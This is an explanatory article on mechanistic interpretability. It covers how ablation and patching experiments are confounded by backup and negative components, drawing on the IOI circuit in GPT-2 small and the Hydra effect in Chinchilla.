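# Backup and Negative Components in Neural Network Circuits

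## How circuits are tested by removing components

Backup components and negative components are two kinds of parts that researchers have found in trained neural networks, mostly language models. A backup component contributes little to the network's answer until researchers remove another component, and then it supports the answer in that component's place. A negative component lowers the score of the correct answer in normal operation. Researchers first described both in 2022, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

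Backup and negative components complicate mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how. The field's basic test is to remove a part and see how performance changes. This test relies on the assumption that removing an important part will reduce performance by roughly as much as the part contributed. When a network has backup or negative components, the drop in performance can't be relied on to match the part's contribution, and sometimes performance doesn't drop at all.

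### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The residual stream runs from input to output and does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it, which researchers call "writing" to the stream.

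The model has two kinds of layers, attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add a separate vector to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that how much weight a head gives each earlier token is separable from what it writes to the stream. A head can therefore attend to the right answer and write a vector that lowers that answer's score. An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time.

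After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, essentially dividing the vector by a factor proportional to its length. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits.

Because the residual stream is a sum, anything a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described some neurons and attention heads that seemed to read information from the stream and write its negative back, which they interpreted as a kind of memory management.

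### Ways of removing a component

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define running a circuit by itself as knocking out every component outside it and reading the logits. The behaviour they studied was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

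Researchers knock out, or ablate, a component by replacing its output, and the results depend on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, and zero is an arbitrary value. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. In the Mary and John sentences, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would preserve the repetition, which is the information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

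Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output that the same component had on some other input. The replacement is therefore a value that the network really produces, but any single one is haphazard, so experimenters usually average the results over many replacements. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats all three kinds of ablation as one operation, in which the experimenter picks a counterfactual value and feeds it to the parts that are unimportant under a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should not change.

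Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the idea from causal statistics to study how neurons and heads carry gender bias, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still treats patching as the main technique with causal origins. It takes two prompts and three forward passes (*PatchLens*, 2026). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first pass runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal activations. The second runs the Colosseum prompt for comparison. The third runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, to measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are English sentences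 about the location of a landmark, the patch leaves those shared features unchanged and tests only what differs between the prompts.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an OR gate, where either of two components, A or B, can produce the answer. Noising either one alone has no effect because the other still supplies the answer, so an experimenter who only runs noising tests concludes that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the answer, so this test identifies both. Ordinary ablation, like noising, tests whether a component is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR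 gates of this sort.

Most experiments in this area report a logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one ("Mary" minus "John"). A component that raises all names equally doesn't change this difference. The measure is also close to linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that only lowers the wrong token's score will look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two scores separately.

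### Direct, indirect and total effect

Ablating a head changes the input of everything after it. Often a researcher wants to know something narrower: what the head does to the output, or to one particular later head, by itself. Path patching answers this by changing a component's output along some routes only. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

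and the input x occurs four times, once for each route through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each occurrence its own copy:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ writes, researchers change x₃ and leave the other three unchanged. Ablating f₀ entirely would also change the route through x₁. The original version of path patching, from Wang and colleagues, is simpler. It freezes all the other heads at their normal values, replaces the output of the head under study, and lets the effect reach its target only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

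For the effect on the output there is a cheaper method, direct logit attribution, which needs no intervention at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, spell out the algebra. The final stream r is the sum of the component outputs, r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ. If the normalisation factor stays at its value from the intact run, the step from the stream to the logits is linear, and the logit of the correct token is

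logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

where w is the direction in the stream that corresponds to that token and b is a constant. The term w·Cᵢ is the direct effect of component i. It leaves out whatever the component does by feeding later ones.

Ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the whole change in the output when the component is changed and everything downstream is recomputed. The indirect effect covers all the routes except the direct one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use the terms this way in *The Hydra Effect*. They point out that one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes a component's direct contribution and may also break later components that depended on it.

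When removing a head lowers the logit by less than the head's direct effect, later components have changed to offset the loss, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the result is negative for a head with a positive direct effect, they call it breakage, because later components have lowered the logit further.

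Wang and colleagues count a route through an MLP layer as direct, while the other two teams count it as indirect, so the same head in the same model can have different "direct effects" in different papers.

In the sum above, with normalisation held fixed, ablating a head changes the logit by the change in that head's term plus the changes in all the later terms. Self-repair is the total of those later changes. Each term's value before the ablation cannot be inferred from this total.

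### Two examples with the same symptom

Suppose that only two heads write anything relevant to the answer, a primary head and a later one. In the first case, the later head is a backup. The primary writes +3 to the logit difference and the backup writes 0, so the score is 3. When the primary is removed, the backup writes +2.5. The score falls by only 0.5, even though the primary had supplied all 3, so self-repair is 2.5.

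In the second case, the later head is negative. The primary writes +3, the negative head writes −1 in response, and the score is 2. Removing the primary leaves the negative head with nothing to respond to, so it writes 0 and the score falls to 0. The loss is 2 and the primary's direct effect is 3, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1.

| Score of the answer | Intact | Primary removed | Later head removed | Both removed |
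|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later head is a backup | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Later head is negative | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

"Repair" is an odd word for the second case. An opposing effect has disappeared, but nothing has taken over the primary's work, and the model no longer prefers the right answer to the wrong one. An experimenter who measures only the total effect can't distinguish this from the first case. If the backup in the first case wrote +1 instead of +2.5, the primary would have a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of exactly 2 in both cases.

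Measuring the later head's contribution before and after removing the earlier head shows whether the later head is a backup or negative. A backup head's contribution rises from 0 to a positive value, while a negative head's rises from a negative value to 0. Removing only the later head also distinguishes them. As the table shows, the score doesn't change if the head is a backup and improves if it is negative. Real networks are messier, and in GPT-2 small Wang and colleagues found both effects at once.

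The second case also makes circuit scores misleading. A proposed circuit that includes the primary but omits the negative head scores 3, while the full model scores 2. By the usual measure, the circuit recovers more than the whole behaviour even though it lacks half of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### The pruning results of 2019

Before anyone had described backups in language models, removal experiments seemed to show that most attention heads were unnecessary. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a trained English-to-French translation model and set its heads to zero one at a time, without retraining. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of them, and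 in 4 of those cases the translations improved. They concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model and penalised the model for every gate it kept open. The full model scored about 30 BLEU, the standard measure of machine translation quality, and removing 38 heads lowered that score by 0.15. The remaining heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

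The natural reading was that a head is dispensable if removing it lowers performance only slightly, and this reading has persisted. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both papers as a sign of redundancy, though it adds that a head's effect can depend on context. Some heads surely are dispensable. In the simplified setting of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), where the number of features to be learned is known, about one head per feature is enough and the rest can be removed.

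But neither of the 2019 experiments justifies the general rule. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, and they saw functions "drift" from one head to another as the number of heads fell. Their result shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but not that the 38 heads were unused in the original.

Michel and colleagues left the weights unchanged, so their test is the closer comparison, but their results also show the limits of removing heads one at a time. Only 4 of the 96 encoder heads significantly lowered the score when removed alone, yet cutting self-attention down to a fifth of its heads lowered it from 36 to around 30. Ranking heads by how much the score fell when each was removed alone was also a worse guide to pruning than ranking them by the model's sensitivity to small changes in each head. These results are consistent with compensation, but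 they do not prove it, because dozens of losses too small to detect can also add up to a large one.

The first example follows the same pattern. Removing the primary lowers performance by 0.5 and removing the backup does not lower it at all, so both heads are nearly worthless under the rule. Yet removing both eliminates performance entirely. The phrase "given the rest of the model" is accurate for each head individually, but it cannot be applied to the two together. In the second example, the rule undervalues the primary by a third and makes the negative head look like a defect. Four heads in the translation model also looked like defects, and removal scores alone cannot show whether they were defects or were reacting to something.

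## Backup and negative heads found in GPT-2 small (2022)

Wang and colleagues found negative and backup heads while trying to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small performs one simple language task. They found the negative heads in their first experiment and the backup heads later, when they checked whether they had missed anything.

### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. The model makes its prediction at the last word, "to".

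Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference between the correct name and the subject averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the subject 99.3% of the time. However, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a later post covering 9 million such sentences, reports that the model can't do the task for some names on the original list, including "Lisa".

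A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sorted them into seven classes. (The conference listing gives 28 heads, but the paper lists 26.) A head's number gives its layer and its place in that layer, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

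| Class | Heads | Function in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
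| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Support the answer when the name movers are gone |

In the example sentence, the duplicate token and induction heads act at the second "John". They write to the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads copy this information to the last word, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

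If this account is right, a second "Mary" should cause the model to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands something over. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" in the middle sentence instead did not have this effect.

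The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of these later layers together turned the logit difference negative, at −1.1. As with the translation heads of 2019, removing parts one at a time gave a poor estimate of their joint importance.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

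Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the part they had just identified. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, then recorded the value that reached the target, which was either the final residual stream or an input to another head. They inserted only that value into a fresh run on the IOI sentence and recomputed everything after it. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route from the head to the target mattered.

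When the target was the final residual stream, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference. Their attention to the correct name averaged 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name, then counted how often that name had one of the five highest logits. This "copy score" was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head, so they called the three heads "name movers".

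The next stage was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". An attention head compares a query from its current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. Patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Without the signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

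The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from altered sentences, for example with the first two names swapped. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. The results roughly fit a sum,

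logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is the position signal and t the name signal. Each is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and t is 0 when the name is random. By this estimate, position counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so something must already have written the position of the first "John" there. Patching into their values identified the duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and the induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". When A is followed by B and A comes up again, induction heads attend to B. They can find B because the previous token heads have written information about A at B's position. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses these links between queries, keys and values to check a newer tracing method.

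### Heads that write against the correct name

In the first round of path patching, Wang and colleagues also found two heads with the opposite effect. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply raised the logit difference, so these heads were lowering it in the intact model.

Both heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but their output lowers the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues, who called them negative name movers, confirmed this by reversing the sign of each head's output and recalculating the copy score. The reversed score was 98%, against 12% for an average head, so the heads write almost exactly the opposite of what a copying head would.

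The heads' weights also support the ablation result. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, identified all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them. Whether a suppressing head hurts performance depends on where it attends. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in the larger GPT-2 medium that attends to the subject and so suppresses the wrong name, which improves performance.

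It is odd that training produces heads that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge. In training, a language model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives one name a probability of 99%, the penalty is only 0.01 when the name is right, but at least 4.6 when another word comes next, because all other words share the remaining 1%. Lowering the name's probability to 90% raises the first penalty to 0.11 but can halve the second, to 2.3. A head that reduces confidence can therefore lower the average penalty over a large body of text in which the confident guess is sometimes wrong, even though it looks harmful on IOI sentences, where that guess is nearly always right.

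Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, and later researchers worked out more precisely what the two heads compute. There was already a sign that their behaviour extends beyond names. The negative name movers also lowered the score of the correct next token on sequences of random tokens repeated twice, where the correct token is the one that followed last time.

### Heads that take over when the name movers are gone

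Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To see whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed mainly responsible for producing the answer.

The result has held up reasonably well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads and measured a fall from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. Their paper, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, presents an automatic way of recovering the backups.

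After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated the first round of path patching. Some heads that had only slightly raised the logit difference were now its main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. The 5% figure therefore combines both changes and doesn't show how much each contributed.

Wang and colleagues selected eight of the newly important heads and called them backup name movers. Each had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class. The class criterion excluded some S-inhibition heads that also supported the answer directly after the knockout. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the selection was arbitrary, but found that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

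The eight heads did not behave alike before the knockout:

- Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled ordinary name movers.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both, which cancels out in the logit difference.
- Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and favoured that name, which is the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attended to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying the name and in another as writing against it. These would have opposite effects on the answer.

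"Backup" thus describes what a head does after a removal, and a head can be a backup even if it was neither idle nor helpful beforehand. Head 11.2 is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the circuit and then removed backups one by one. Removing 11.2 caused the largest single drop, from 1.37 to 0.95. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of removal, but by then 11.2 was clearly supporting the right answer.

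Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. A comment under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-Neo seems to have some backup heads, and another commenter recalled that its developers trained it without dropout.

### Three tests for a circuit

The backup heads showed that a circuit can match a model's performance and still leave out heads the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. All three use F(C), the average logit difference when circuit C runs alone. M is the full model, K is a set of heads to remove, and C∖K is the circuit without those heads.

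**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay close when the same heads are missing from both:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. For each head v there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v after K makes a large difference:

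|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and joined by an OR gate. A proposed circuit consisting only of C₁ is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still has C₂ and performs as well as before.

The same example shows why the minimality test needs the set K. Suppose the researcher now proposes both circuits together. Removing any single head changes nothing because the other circuit still supplies the answer, so every head looks unnecessary. But if C₂ is removed first, as the set K, then removing a head from C₁ destroys the performance. A backup head likewise has to be tested with the heads it backs up already removed.

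### How the circuit scored

The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which is 87% of the full performance.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes and showed that this figure depends heavily on how the test is run. The score fell when they used outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages. It also fell when they knocked out heads at every position in the sentence, including the positions where the circuit uses them, which the original test spared. Removing connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%. They found this last result worrying because that version of the test matches the circuit's description most closely.

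They also found that scores varied widely between individual sentences. On many, the circuit did much better or much worse than the model, and a few extreme scores ran to tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore average 87% partly because its errors in opposite directions cancel.

Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested samples. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between circuit and model. They then built sets greedily, at each step adding whichever of ten randomly chosen heads widened the gap most. Some of these sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (coincidentally the same as the faithfulness percentage), so the circuit no longer behaved like the model after they were removed.

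The damaging sets followed no obvious pattern. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues therefore knew that their circuit was incomplete but could not tell what was missing.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some narrowly. The weakest backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score, and their effect was this large only after the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

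Removing name mover head 9.9 from the circuit lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 too unexpectedly raised the score to 2.11, so a head that supports the answer in the intact model was lowering the score once the other two were missing. Heads in the later layers probably responded to the loss of 9.6, but the scores alone can't confirm this. The minimality formula uses absolute values, so a rise in the score counts as evidence that a head matters, just as a fall does.

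### The naive circuit

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that a researcher might have proposed without knowing about backup or negative heads. This naive circuit contained the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two of the induction heads, and two of the duplicate token heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the naive circuit was at least as faithful.

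Leaving out the backup heads lowers a circuit's score only slightly as long as the name movers are working, while leaving out the negative heads raises it. In the minimality tests, the complete circuit scored 2.62, somewhat below the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result. Removing head 11.10 raised the score to 3.13, and removing head 10.7 instead raised it to 3.27. Removing both raised it to 4.07, higher than the full model's score.

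The naive circuit also lacks some helpful heads, which lowers its score. For instance, after the negative heads were removed, removing induction head 5.9 lowered the larger circuit's score from 4.07 to 3.33. Wang and colleagues did not break down the naive circuit's score in this way, but the most likely explanation for its close match is that the effects of leaving out negative and helpful heads roughly cancelled out. Faithfulness compares only the total scores of the circuit and the full model, so it can't detect such a cancellation.

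Knocking out heads in both the circuit and the model shows the difference. Without its name movers, the naive circuit had no class of heads left to copy the correct name to the output, while the full model lost only 5% of its logit difference. The model also performed much better than the naive circuit when heads were removed at random. The 26-head circuit passed both tests, but the largest gaps the greedy search found between it and the model were about as large as those for the naive circuit.

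## Compensation between layers in a larger model (2023)

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model on one task. McGrath and colleagues found a similar kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that test factual recall. DeepMind trained this 32-layer model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of compensation.

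They called the compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows and removing a layer still does some harm on average.

The researchers originally aimed to automate ablation studies. A program that removes components in order of importance needs a reliable way to measure it, but the two obvious measures, direct effect and total effect, gave different results.

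### The prompts and the ablations

The prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset built for testing methods that edit a model's factual knowledge. Each entry has a subject, a relation, the true object and a false but plausible one. In one entry, the subject is the baseball player Honus Wagner and the relation is "professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts, each of which joined a subject to its relation and left out both objects, so the model had to supply the fact itself.

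For each prompt, they followed the token that the intact model scored highest at the last position.

The measure is this token's logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary, so a change that raises every token's logit equally doesn't count. Unlike the logit difference in the IOI experiments, it doesn't compare the token with a particular wrong answer, so a layer that raises the logits of all sports together will appear to support "baseball".

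McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time, either all the attention heads in a layer or a whole MLP layer. They used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts from the dataset. On average, these replacements reduced the layer's direct effect to about zero.

The ablation changed the layer's output only at the last position. Later attention layers could still attend to the words of the subject and get the information needed to recall the fact.

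### Direct effect against total effect

To define their measures, McGrath and colleagues treated the network as a causal graph, in which earlier variables determine each layer's output. Let Y be the logit of the leading token, Z the output of the layer under study, and M the outputs of the other layers. In the intact run, Z has the value z and M has the value m. The notation do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets Z to z′, whatever the earlier layers computed. The three effects are

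total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y

where Y alone is the logit in the intact run and m′ stands for the other layers' ablation values. Setting M = m holds the other layers at their intact values.

Removing a helpful layer has a negative direct effect. If normalisation is held fixed, the size of this effect equals the layer's contribution under direct logit attribution minus the replacement's contribution. The comparisons below use these sizes.

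McGrath and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly by feeding later layers. The effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct, since few layers remained to respond to them. In the layers between, removing a layer that strongly promoted the leading token often did surprisingly little harm.

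### One prompt before and after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring every layer's direct effect in the intact network and again after an ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 on a single factual prompt.

In the intact run, layer 18 made a large contribution to the leading token's logit. The researchers then replaced its output at the last position and let the later layers recompute. Earlier layers could not change, because information in the network only flows forward. Averaged over the replacements, layer 18's contribution fell to about zero, while attention layer 20's rose substantially. The contributions of the other attention layers stayed almost the same.

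The MLP layers' contributions, by contrast, kept much the same pattern from layer to layer, but many shrank. Late MLP layers that had lowered the leading token's score now lowered it less. This change and the increased contribution from layer 20 both pushed the token's score up.

In this example, layer 20 may only have restored the token's score, or it may also have supplied information that other layers normally get from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues noted that researchers would have to ablate several layers together to find out.

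### How much the later layers restored

To go beyond single examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts and added up the responses. Their measure of compensation is

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

where the sum covers every later attention and MLP layer, and "direct effect" means a layer's contribution to the leading token's logit. When they ablated an attention layer, they counted the MLP layer with the same number as a later layer, because it comes after the attention layer.

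Suppose an attention layer contributes 2 to the logit. If removing it raises the later layers' contributions by a total of 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, so those layers have made up 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues report compensation of about 70% at the middle layers, where it was strongest.

For each attention layer, they also fitted a line relating the layer's direct effect on each prompt to the compensation after the layer was removed. The slope estimates the share of the direct effect that was restored. It was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so compensation was typically incomplete.

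The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the later layers' response was, not how much of the loss they restored. The line would explain all the variance even if later layers always restored exactly half of a loss.

### Takeover by attention layers and erasure by MLP layers

The 70% figure combines the responses of later attention layers and MLP layers, and the balance between them changes with depth. Attention layers made up a considerably larger part of the response after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of the total, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from MLP layers.

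This makes "Hydra effect" a poor description of the result at layer 23. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect in one passage, but their breakdown shows that hardly any of the response came from another attention layer taking over. Most came from MLP layers that had been lowering the leading token's score and now lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues called this behaviour erasure. It resembles the memory management that Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021, but the experiment doesn't establish the purpose of erasure. Lowering the leading token's score might also correct overconfidence, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the MLP layers recalibrate the model's predictions across a wider range of tokens.

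The distinction affects how researchers should judge a layer's importance. If a later attention layer takes over after a layer is removed, the removed layer's direct effect is a better measure of its work in the intact model than its total effect, because the later layer wasn't doing that work before. If MLP layers erase part of what a layer writes, its direct effect overstates its net contribution even in the intact model. For example, a layer that writes +2 and causes later layers to write −1.4 adds only 0.6 to the score, so the total effect is closer to its net contribution.

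Later work confirms that layers oppose one another in ordinary operation, though not always in the way McGrath and colleagues observed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's vector tended to partly oppose the vector from the layer just before it. The opposition grew when the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's contribution, so the later layer was responding to it.

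This correction involves both attention and MLP layers and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Patrawala and colleagues also measured opposition between whole vectors, not its effect on one token. Their result supports the general idea that layers undo one another's effects, but it doesn't replicate the late MLP erasure in Chinchilla.

### A toy model of erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues used a small equation to show how both responses can hide the effect of an ablation:

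y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is an earlier component that normally copies it (x = u), and f is a later component that can respond to both. The output y is the sum of x and f. The question is which functions f leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to zero.

One answer is erasure, f = −x. The later component cancels whatever the earlier one writes, so the output is zero both before and after the ablation.

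The other case is self-repair, where f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. The later component writes nothing in the intact network and supplies the whole signal after the ablation, so the output stays at u.

With u = 3, the values are:

| Case | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, x removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

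In both cases, x has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0, and ablating x raises the later component's contribution by 3. The cases differ in what the later component wrote before the ablation, which was 0 for self-repair and −3 for erasure. The backup and negative heads in the earlier example also differed in what they wrote before the ablation.

In Chinchilla, erasure corresponds to the late MLP layers, and self-repair corresponds to attention layer 20 taking over from layer 18. Both matches are approximate. Complete erasure would leave the attention layer with no net influence on the answer, but the real MLP layers remove only part of what it writes. Self-repair is perfect in the toy model, but in Chinchilla it did not make up for about 30% of a removed middle layer's direct effect. Chinchilla often showed both responses to the same ablation.

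The self-repair function also gives a strange result when the disturbance is small. If the earlier component weakens slightly and x falls from 3 to 2.7, x no longer equals u. This makes f jump from 0 to 3, so the output almost doubles, from 3 to 5.7.

A gradual response avoids this problem. For example, with f = 0.7(u − x), the later component writes nothing in the intact network and restores 70% of any loss, however small. Partial erasure, f = −0.7x, responds to a change in x by the same amount, but its contribution in the intact network is negative instead of zero.

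McGrath and colleagues described the effects they measured as approximately linear, which fits a gradual response better than an all-or-nothing one. However, they compared different prompts and did not weaken a layer by degrees on the same prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu later ran such graded tests on other models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) and also found nearly linear responses.

### Whole layers, one kind of prompt and one closed model

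An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so a rise in the total can have several causes. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both backup heads and the negative head 10.7, and all of them shifted towards the answer when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Someone measuring only the layer's total would see a single increase. The rise in Chinchilla's layer 20 could come from heads taking over, from negative heads weakening, or from both.

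Rushing and Nanda pointed out that the study covered only whole layers and Counterfact prompts, which are short and ask for a fact about a named subject. Their own work examined individual heads on more varied text. McGrath and colleagues themselves asked how common the effect is across ordinary training text, whether text length matters, and whether the same heads take over in different contexts.

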